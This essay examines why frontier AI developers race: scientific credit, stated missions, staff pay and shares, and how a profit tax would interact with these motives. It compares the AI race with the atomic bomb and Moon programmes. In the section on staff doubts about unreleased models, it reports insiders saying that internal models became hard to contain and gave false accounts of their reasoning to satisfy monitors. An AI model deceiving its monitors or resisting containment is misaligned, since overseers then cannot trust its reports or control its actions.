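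VandeHei calls Hassabis "a scientist and purist" who doubted that making language models ever larger would achieve as much as it has. Altman and Amodei took an early lead by doing that, and VandeHei describes Hassabis as now scrambling to recapture his "magic and glory." This is a journalist's characterization, and Hassabis may be more worried about what his rivals would do with AGI, or about Google's search business.

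Hassabis's career suggests that scientific ambition does not always make people race. He did not want this race, but he sped up once rivals were ahead of him, as Hill and Stein's model would predict. A tax on Alphabet's AI profits would not make a Nobel Prize less attractive, though it could make Alphabet less willing to pay for the computing power needed to win another.

### Why developers who want credit keep secrets

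Frontier developers publish far less about how they build their models than they did a decade ago, and they keep some of their best models private for months. In Merton's account, scientists get credit only for what they publish, so people who wanted only priority would have little reason to be so secretive.

Some secrecy is normal in a priority race. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated their findings before journal publication, because a competitor could use them. Anthropic's ten days of silence about its 3-SAT algorithm fit that pattern, but permanent secrecy doesn't, because a developer that never publishes gets no credit.

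AI developers have a way around this problem that most scientists lack. A company can get public credit by showing that its model won a contest or proved a theorem, without revealing to competitors how it trained the model. Developers have published proofs with no commercial value and kept highly valuable training methods secret, as one would expect from companies that want both prestige and profit.

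Safety and fear of rivals can also justify secrecy. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to OpenAI's other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could copy the work. He added that sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps medium term, "for recruitment purposes." That motive makes OpenAI's early openness poor evidence that its founders valued shared knowledge for its own sake. Because Sutskever had already given a safety reason for secrecy, OpenAI's later secrecy does not prove that the founders had come to care only about money.

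Secrecy harms individual researchers more than it harms their employer. The company can announce that its model is the best in the world, while the person who found the crucial improvement may be unable to tell anyone outside the company. A researcher who cares mostly about scientific credit has reason to leave for a university or a more open laboratory, unless the work, the mission or the pay makes up for the lost credit.

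## Stated missions and ideology

Most frontier developers have published a mission statement describing the public purpose they want to serve. People who believe in such a purpose might race even if winning brought no money. But a mission statement also helps a company hire and win public support, so a company interested only in profit would have good reason to publish one too.

### The founding texts compared

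The table compares the aims of seven developers. Five of them have published statements: OpenAI's launch announcement (2015), Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), xAI's *Our Mission*, the home page of Safe Superintelligence Inc., and Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter by Mark Zuckerberg. Google DeepMind's founders summed up their aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his aims in interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024.

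| Developer | What it wants to build | For whom | Reason for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Digital intelligence," eventually at human level | Humanity as a whole | None, though it wants to be a leading institution when human-level AI arrives |
| Anthropic | Frontier models to study, and methods for making powerful AI safe | Society | Research on weaker models might miss the worst dangers |
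| Google DeepMind | General intelligence | Humanity, through science | None |
| xAI | AI that speeds up scientific discovery | Humanity | None |
| Meta | A "personal superintelligence" | Each individual | The rest of this decade will probably decide how people use the technology |
| Safe Superintelligence Inc. | A safe superintelligence and no other product | Not stated | None, though it plans to advance "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead |
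| DeepSeek | AGI | Anyone, since it releases its models openly | China should produce original ideas instead of following others |

Seven months before OpenAI's announcement, Altman told Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first. The announcement contains no hint of a race. The founders had $1 billion in commitments and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They had a practical reason not to mention Google. In the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman tells Musk that entering the field as a neutral group would be the best way to "bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution."

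OpenAI has since edited the announcement. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the original text on the day of the launch, which said OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The version now on OpenAI's website replaces "as is possible safely" with "as possible." The change may be purely stylistic, but it removed the announcement's only explicit mention of safety.

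Safe Superintelligence is relevant to a profit tax because it wants to go as fast as possible even though it has no products to sell and describes itself as insulated from "short-term commercial pressures." If that is sincere, removing the pressure to make sales does not remove the wish for speed. Its investors may still expect a large return later.

### Two surveys of stated goals

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects trying to build AGI. The stated goal tended to be advancing knowledge for academic projects and benefiting humanity for corporate ones.

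The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise and found 72 active projects. It sorted their stated goals into six categories, and a project could fall into more than one.

| Stated goal | What the AGI is for | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | Benefiting humanity, for example by reducing poverty and disease | 38 |
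| Intellectualist | The achievement of building it, or further research | 26 |
| Transhumanist | Benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings | 5 |
| Profit | Making money for its builders | 3 |
| Ecocentric | Benefiting ecosystems | 3 |
| Animal welfare | Benefiting nonhuman animals | 3 |
| None found | – | 18 |

Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. The number is low partly because Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements by a project and its members. A company that advertised its future AGI to business customers did not count as seeking profit unless it said so. The researchers warn that the true number of profit-seeking projects may be larger. No project stated that it wanted military advantage or the personal benefit of its builders.

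Stated goals also varied with the type of institution. Of the 45 corporate projects, 26 had humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic projects had intellectual ones. Companies and universities may attract different people, or people may give the reasons their customers and colleagues like to hear.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched again for projects active in 2017, using new sources such as a database of companies, and found 70 instead of 45. Of the 70, 33 had humanitarian goals, so the rise to 38 by 2020 was small.

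The surveys are now mostly of historical interest because the field has changed so much since then. In 2020, 30 of the 72 projects were small, with roughly five or fewer full-time staff. The four large ones were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-simulation projects, and only DeepMind and OpenAI became frontier developers. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence did not yet exist.

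Fitzgerald and colleagues saw the growing number of corporate projects as a possible sign of "profit-R&D synergy," in which long-term AGI research also makes money in the short term. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell the models they build while working toward AGI, so a tax on their profits would take money from them whether they are motivated by mission or by profit.

### Beliefs that support racing

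Developers who want to help humanity have a reason to hurry if delay means more deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and an AGI that cured many diseases could save some of them. But an AGI built in a hurry might kill people. If having AGI a year earlier would save 20 million lives and a disaster would kill all 8 billion people, hurrying is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of disaster by less than 0.25 percentage points. The threshold is even lower for anyone who also counts future generations.

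A believer can reply that waiting does not automatically make AI safer, so those who want a delay should show that it would reduce the risk by at least that much. That is fair, but the argument supports faster progress in general much better than it supports trying to be first, because it concerns when the world gets AGI rather than who builds it. If a rival would have finished three months later, a developer that wins saves 5 million lives, and the acceptable increase in risk falls to about 0.06 percentage points.

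Anthropic mainly argues that safety research needs frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Renting access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers need to retrain it and study its inner workings. Anthropic also admitted that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, and that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

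Anthropic's own founders illustrate that danger. While at OpenAI, they led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, partly because they thought an AI that could read and write would be easier to teach about human values. GPT-3 also led to ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into the race. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objects that Anthropic never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom would have strong reasons to speed up.

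Anthropic could answer that other companies will build these models anyway, and that the most safety-conscious researchers would be studying outdated models if they had no frontier laboratory of their own. This argument justifies staying near the frontier but not leading it, since a close second has almost equally capable models to study. It also gives Anthropic no reason to oppose a tax that slowed every developer equally, because the frontier would move more slowly and Anthropic could keep up for less money.

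Other people consider progress good in itself. Zuckerberg points out that 200 years ago 90% of people were farmers growing food to survive, and technology has since freed most people to do other things. xAI, now part of SpaceX, still presents itself in SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* as a company for accelerating scientific discovery. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says Alan Turing's 1950 paper inspired him with the idea of a machine that could solve problems no person could.

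Past progress is a poor guide to AI because people could usually correct the mistakes of earlier technologies after seeing the damage. Anthropic warned that some problems might appear only once AI systems are able to deceive people, when those problems could be much harder to correct. The wish to understand the universe is a reason to do research but not to rush, since the universe will be just as interesting in 2040. An enthusiast might reply that past fears about technology were often exaggerated and that people alive today would like to see the answers. That makes the impatience understandable but does not justify imposing a serious risk on everyone else.

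The belief that the right country or values must lead in AI is now prominent in Washington. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compares the proposals that AI executives published in July 2026. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, worried that concentrated control would weaken America and empower a few gatekeepers. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop powerful models.

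Zuckerberg also applied the argument to companies. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* quotes him as writing that if labs that build for institutions lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals." Unlike the fear that a rival will be careless, this concern applies even to a safe rival if it builds for institutions. The argument also suits Meta's business, because the superintelligence Zuckerberg wants, one that "knows us deeply," would be valuable to a company that depends on advertising.

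However, speed is an unreliable way to spread good values. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably honest and harmless, and a country that builds such AI first does not spread its values if it cannot control the AI. A lead may also be brief. Axios reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had reached the frontier by July 2026.

Supporters can answer that even a short lead helps a country set international standards. As Amodei proposes, they can also try to keep the lead by restricting China's access to chips, which does not require American companies to go any faster. Liang's wish for China to stop following others shows that people in China have national ambitions too.

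### How a mission works inside a company

OpenAI's founders used the mission to recruit people who could earn more elsewhere. In the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, drafts of the 2015 announcement by Musk and Altman include a warning that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer." The published version replaces this with a warning that the work is difficult. While DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, Altman reported that the recruits felt great and were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The mission probably helped keep them, but OpenAI also raised their pay.

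Brockman described the mission's usefulness most openly on 31 January 2018, after Musk wrote that day that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google." Brockman replied that the mission would increasingly be "a superpower" as AGI grew near, and that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground." He thought that to keep that high ground, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, give governments unbiased advice and do public good for other researchers.

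He also wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. The Cold War slogan expressed a preference for communist rule over nuclear war, and here it meant that OpenAI would rather lose to a rival than risk a catastrophe. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race."

The email was private, but Brockman was trying to win back a donor who feared AI, and in it he called the moral high ground a tool. He also proposed building a massive data centre and growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He apparently saw no conflict between refusing a reckless race and preparing to compete with Google on that scale.

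A mission can justify each further step because it names a goal without limiting the means. In a March 2019 draft announcement of its capped-profit company, OpenAI explained that it had feared becoming an ordinary for-profit would mean giving up its mission. It adopted the cap as a compromise and removed it six years later. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had "innovated so much on corporate structure" around a mission he called "invariant."

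All of this can happen even if everyone is sincere. Someone who believes OpenAI's success is the best way to make AGI benefit everyone will accept whatever OpenAI needs to succeed, and each change looks modest compared with the last. That person might even go further than a profit-seeker, who would stop when the expected return no longer covered the cost.

People who stop believing tend to leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and those who remain hear fewer objections. Anthropic acknowledged in *Core views* that its expectation of rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development."

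### Belief or justification

A belief that really drives a developer should sometimes lead it to do things a profit-seeker would avoid. The table gives an example for each belief above.

| Belief | What a developer that acted on it would do |
|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | Put medical research ahead of more profitable uses |
| Safety research needs frontier models | Stay close behind the leader, and slow down when the leader does |
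| Progress is good in itself | Publish its methods so that others can build on them |
| The right values must lead | Help a developer that shares those values and is ahead |

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won an enormous audience. Anthropic began to deploy Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude might not have been ready for customers anyway, but Anthropic's decision to give up the chance to be first is hard to explain by profit.

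The same belief explains less of what Anthropic does now. A critic claims in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that Anthropic's leaders once gave staff and investors the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. That policy would have suited a company that needed frontier models only for research. Anthropic needs another reason to justify leading, such as Amodei's view that a leader can influence other developers.

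DeepSeek's openness fits Liang's stated aims, and most American developers' secrecy about their methods suggests that love of progress is not their main motive. But openness can also help a newcomer attract researchers, as OpenAI's founders knew. Meta's case is equally ambiguous. PPC Land reports that Zuckerberg's 2026 letter describes a "dynamic auction mechanism" for paid computing power but gives no details. An auction could favour the rich institutions that he wants to keep from dominating, and a company that only wanted to sell computing power might also hold one.

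Another test is whether a developer states in advance what would change its mind. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody should build advanced AI if making it safe proved impossible, and that Anthropic's job would then be to raise the alarm. But it also warned that AI might look safe in that case until very powerful systems existed, and it did not name a result that would make it stop before then. Its later pledge to pause training came closer to naming one, but Anthropic has since dropped that pledge.

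## What laboratory staff say and what pay they give up

A frontier developer now needs thousands of employees to carry out the mission its founders wrote, and it competes for them with pay and shares as well as with that mission. Staff have said a good deal about what they fear from AI but much less about why they work on it.

### The petition of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that these companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier." It does not call for a slowdown yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that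 the tools would be for use if one ever became necessary.

The petition had 1,171 signatures soon after publication. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports 1,273 on 30 July and lists xAI, Microsoft and Amazon among the signers' employers. Willison (2026) puts the count at 1,324 a few days later. Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees by November, so the signers were a small minority of the industry. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the petition or never seen it.

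Many of the signers were company leaders. Amodei and at least four of Anthropic's other co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. An employee of either company therefore risked little by signing. The risk had looked much greater two years earlier, in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. Every current OpenAI employee who signed that letter did so anonymously.

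The petition attributes the race to "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment calling it a "deadly race" that nobody is willing to leave unilaterally. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, thought an American-backed effort was vital to "the liberties of the free world." John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

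"Competitive pressure" could mean fear of losing customers or fear of what a rival would do with the lead. The petition does suggest that these employees don't value speed for its own sake, since they want a way to slow everyone down.

### What the surveys ask

Anthropic polled its staff in August 2026 and compared their answers with those of 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

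According to a Korean summary of the study, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees from all departments answered over four days, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match the workforce. The respondents were about a quarter of the company's November headcount. Members of the public could answer "don't know," and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know."

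The survey covered what AI will be able to do, how widely employers will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. The answers are forecasts, so they do not show why anyone works at Anthropic. When the researchers fed the answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median employee's expectations implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public.

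Someone who expects growth like that has equally strong reasons to want careful people in charge of AI and to want shares in a company that sells it. An engineer who expects AI to do most of their job within four years might also want to earn as much as possible before then.

In the best-known survey of the wider field, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. About 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and about 38% said faster progress would. Researchers as a whole were far more divided about speed than the petition's signers, as expected, since people sign a petition only if they agree with it. Most of these researchers did not work at frontier developers, and their estimates of risk do not measure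 anyone's motives either.

### Who is left to answer

People who think it is wrong to build frontier AI seldom take jobs at frontier developers, and some employees who come to think so leave. A survey of current staff would exclude those who left, such as Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who quit over safety in September 2026. On the day the company's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters.

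The kind of person who joins has probably changed too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. People who joined in 2021 took a chance on a new company with no product. By 2026 a job there also offered shares in one of the most valuable companies in the world, which would attract people with little interest in the mission.

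Employees answering their employer's own poll may also worry that a manager could trace their answers, or may want the published results to make the company look good. Even personal writing can pass through the employer first. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic and said that he had shown the post to its communications staff before publishing it. He also stressed that he was speaking only for himself. The company may have changed nothing, but a reader cannot know whether he would have written the same post without showing it to anyone.

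### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Anonymous interviews avoid some of this pressure. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They said that in internal tests the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain, and that some had produced false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

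Researchers and other employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. This is some of the most direct testimony staff have given about motives, but it concerns their executives' motives rather than their own. The psychologist Chip Heath found in 1999 that people tend to think others care more about pay than they themselves do, so employees may overestimate their executives' interest in money and underestimate their own.

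We cannot tell from two dozen sources how many of their several thousand colleagues agree with them, and worried people have more reason to contact a journalist. The companies did not deny the concern in their replies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us."

Some of the employees who wanted training to stop apparently stayed in their jobs. They may hope to make the work safer from inside, think that a replacement would be less careful, or be waiting for their shares. Any of these reasons would keep a frightened researcher working on the next model.

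### How a pay cut can reveal what people value

Economists infer people's motives from what they give up. If two jobs are the same except that one is more pleasant or more worthwhile, the employer offering the better job can pay less and still fill it. The difference in pay is called a compensating differential. A researcher who takes $300,000 a year from one laboratory over $500,000 from another must value something about the first job at $200,000 a year or more.

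The pay people give up is hard to measure because the best people get the best offers in every respect. Suppose a strong scientist can earn $120,000 at a company that forbids publishing or $100,000 at one that allows it, while a weaker scientist can earn $90,000 or $75,000. Publishing would cost the strong scientist $20,000 and the weaker one $15,000. But if the strong scientist chooses to publish and the weaker one takes the higher salary, comparing their salaries makes the job with publishing seem to pay $10,000 more.

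The economist Scott Stern avoided this error in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing several offers made to the same person. He asked job-seeking biologists with doctorates about their offers, including those they had turned down. Employers that let scientists publish offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay than employers that did not. These scientists gave up pay for the chance to earn the kind of credit that also drives races for priority.

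Frontier developers now keep most of their methods secret, so by Stern's reasoning they should have to pay scientists more than an open laboratory would. A mission that staff believe in should reduce the pay they have to offer. Comparing pay between two jobs shows only the combined value of everything else that differs between them, including colleagues, equipment, prospects and the mission.

### What OpenAI's first recruits gave up

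In February 2016 Brockman emailed Musk to ask how high to bid for scientists, and his figures allow a rough version of Stern's comparison. New recruits could expect a $175,000 salary and a bonus of about $125,000, which they could take as shares in Y Combinator or SpaceX. Founding team members received $275,000 and some Y Combinator stock. Brockman also listed what other companies were paying or offering.

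| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms, per year, before the founding team's stock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | $275,000 | Joined |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google, mostly stock) | $275,000 | Joined, then returned to Google in 2017 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (Facebook, much of it stock) | $300,000 | Stayed at Facebook |
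| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | $275,000 | Joined |

Zaremba seems to have given up nearly $1 million a year, less whatever his Y Combinator stock was worth. Facebook had put nothing in writing, so he may have given up less. Schulman gave up almost nothing, although he thought he could have negotiated $300,000 from DeepMind. Brockman reported that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about taking such a large pay cut.

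These choices are unusually informative because OpenAI was a nonprofit and had no shares to give. Nobody who joined in 2016 could have expected to gain directly from a rise in OpenAI's value, though a researcher might have expected the experience to raise his pay later. Money therefore doesn't easily explain Zaremba's choice. His motive is less clear, since OpenAI also offered him talented colleagues and the freedom to publish.

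Staff who accept lower pay for a mission don't necessarily want to race for it, but the money they give up can help their employer race. If 20 researchers each accept $500,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere, the laboratory saves $10 million a year, which it can spend on chips. A profit tax would not change the staff's belief in the mission, so much of that saving would remain.

Staff would give up only so much pay. In 2018 Brockman said that OpenAI lost people almost entirely over pay. He had a reason to emphasise the problem, because OpenAI was seeking funding at the time, and people who resign often blame pay because it offends nobody. Even if he was right, those who stayed may have cared a great deal about the mission. Employees who value the mission more than the extra pay they could get elsewhere will stay, so those who leave will mostly be people who valued the two about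 equally. How many of these people a laboratory keeps depends on how much its rivals offer.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by hiring their researchers. Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Meta's managers said he was exaggerating. Within weeks several OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, who became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory.

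A year later Zhao signed *Pacing the Frontier* and warned in his comment of "unprecedented social and safety risks." Outsiders do not know how much pay influenced his move to Meta, but he shared the concern of signers who had stayed at OpenAI, so the move does not show that he was indifferent to the danger.

Tulloch had by then left Facebook (now Meta), worked at OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that he had refused a package from Meta that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. He joined Meta that October. A refusal can simply be part of a negotiation. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a young researcher with his own start-up, turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million.

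Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and that he would not raise individual salaries to match its offers. Those employees may have given up no money by refusing. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and by late November 2026 its stock market value was close to $1 trillion, about 16 times as much. If an employee would have lost shares worth $5 million at the March 2025 price by leaving, those shares could have been worth nearly $80 million to them by staying, before allowing for new shares Anthropic issued in between. Anyone who foresaw half of that gain would have had a purely financial reason to refuse $30 million from Meta.

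An observer cannot infer a non-financial motive from a refused offer without knowing what the employee expected their current employer's shares to be worth. This was not a problem with OpenAI in 2016, because it had no shares. Almost every frontier developer now pays partly in shares, and the people who believe most strongly in a company's mission probably also have the highest hopes for its share price.

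Motives are easier to infer when people are willing to give up shares. Daniel Kokotajlo left the race for a non-financial reason. He quit OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

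### Anthropic's questions to job candidates

Anthropic has the same difficulty judging its own applicants' motives. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* that Amodei worries people are joining for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers now ask candidates directly about money. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that one question is what candidates would do if the company's stock fell to zero. The question is sensible, but any candidate who wants the shares can guess the right answer. Anthropic's decision to ask suggests it thinks money attracts some applicants.

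Amodei also asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes him saying that after five such messages "the other company gets really sick of it." The messages might push rivals to take safety more seriously. They are less useful as a record of why people chose Anthropic, because an employee who came for the shares is unlikely to say so in a message the boss asked for. Anthropic would learn more by offering some candidates a choice between its usual package and a smaller one with more say over safety research, but it could lose those candidates to rivals who are also bidding for them.

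## Past technology races run for reasons other than profit

Governments and scientists have raced for technologies before without expecting to make money from them. The United States built the atomic bomb out of fear of Germany and landed people on the Moon to beat the Soviet Union. In the race to read the human genome, a company hoping for profit competed with scientists working on public and charitable money. These races are over, so researchers can check what kept people going and what made them stop, which nobody can yet do for AI.

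### The atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard, to whom Amodei has compared himself, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After German chemists split the uranium atom, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt urging American work on uranium. After the first chain reaction in December 1942, Szilard shook hands with Enrico Fermi, who had led the experiment, and said he thought the day would go down as a black day in the history of mankind. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on what such episodes mean for AI, quotes the remark.

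The United States raced to build the atomic bomb so that Germany would not be the only country with one. The government paid for everything, and nobody expected to sell the bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost from 1942 to 1946 at $2.2 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its most expensive year, the project's spending equaled 0.4% of the country's economic output.

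Du Pont, the chemical company that built the plutonium plant at Hanford, insisted on taking no profit and no patents, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account. Its fee was one dollar, though it asked the government to protect it against losses. Du Pont may have been concerned about its reputation as well as its country, since critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its earnings from the First World War.

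The hurry was clearest at Hanford. Engineers normally enlarge a process in steps, but the only working reactor at the start of 1943 had run at 0.2 kilowatts. Making one gram of plutonium a day takes 500 to 1,500 kilowatts, at least 2,500 times as much power, and Hanford had to produce much more than a gram. According to Smyth, "no engineer or scientist in his right mind" would attempt such a leap in peacetime. The government built a smaller plant in Tennessee to learn from, but Du Pont had to design Hanford's reactors without waiting to see how that plant worked.

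Germany had by then given up on a bomb. Its leaders decided against a full programme in June 1942 because they expected it to take three to four years and needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*, adds that the Germans did not fear an Allied bomb the way the Allies feared a German one. He thinks the popular idea of a close race is wrong.

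The Allies found this out slowly. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that by November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led the American search for the German project, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. His evidence was documents his team found in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit as later pointing out that this was eight months before the first American test.

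The work did not slow that winter, as it should have if fear of Germany had been the only motive. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear.

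*Rotblat Account* gives the reasons Rotblat's colleagues offered for staying. The most common was curiosity, since they wanted to see whether their calculations were right before joining any debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these three groups, who at least worried about the question, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

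Rotblat wrote this 40 years later and did not count how many scientists held each motive, so his account is better evidence of which motives existed than of how common each was. Secrecy may also have kept many of his colleagues from learning what Goudsmit had found. Security officers accused Rotblat of spying. He easily refuted their evidence, but they still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. He had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his example could not persuade anyone else to leave.

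The project's leaders had found other uses for the bomb. Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. According to Wellerstein, the aim gradually changed from deterring Germany to making a first strike against Japan. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned to restrict the bomb's use against Japan. The United States dropped two bombs in August. The project formally ended in 1946, but American weapons work continued.

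So the race continued for at least eight months after its stated reason had gone. A new enemy, curiosity, career concerns and a nearly complete factory system kept it going. AI developers who race out of fear of a rival could also keep racing if that fear proved groundless. Many of them share the curiosity, and their employees have far more money at stake than Rotblat's colleagues did.

*Are you really in a race?* argues that scientists' mistaken fear of a German bomb brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That figure is a guess about what would have happened without the Manhattan Project. The fear is also easier to call a mistake now than it was in 1939, when even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was a good reason to build one. That justification was much weaker after November 1944. American intelligence later made the opposite error about the Soviet Union,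 which tested a bomb in 1949. According to Houghton's dissertation on nuclear intelligence, officials had not expected one before 1953.

The United States taxed profits very heavily at the time. Tax Notes (2022) dates the wartime tax on "excess" profits to 1940, when the top rate was 50%. By 1942 the top rate had reached 90%, although relief provisions reduced what many companies paid. One method of calculating the excess counted only profits above a normal return on invested capital, which made the tax close to a rent tax. The government could also recover "excessive profits" directly from military contractors, a power that the U.S. Supreme Court upheld.

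The wartime profit tax did not slow the atomic bomb project, and nobody intended it to. The government covered the builders' costs, and its largest plutonium contractor had given up all profit beyond a one-dollar fee, of which a 90% tax would take 90 cents. The tax even helped the project slightly, since Roosevelt wanted taxes to pay for about two-thirds of wartime spending, which included the bomb. A profit tax slows only those who need the profit, and a government that wants to win a race can spend the revenue on it.

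### The Moon landing

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. President John F. Kennedy reacted by asking his advisers for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win" (The Planetary Society, *How much did the Apollo program cost?*). The following month, when the United States had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, he committed the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

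We know Kennedy's private view of the project because he recorded a meeting on 21 November 1962 with James Webb, the head of NASA, about whether an extra $400 million or so would bring the first landing forward by about six months. The JFK Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* shows them disagreeing about what the programme was for. Webb wanted the United States to be pre-eminent in space generally, including in space science, while Kennedy wanted everything tied to reaching the Moon before the Russians. Kennedy said it was, "whether we like it or not, in a sense a race," and that coming second by six months would be very serious.

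He also told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." He said he would not have spent six or seven billion dollars to learn about it when the country also needed to find out about cancer. He thought the only justification for spending so much so fast was to show that the United States had started behind and overtaken the Soviet Union.

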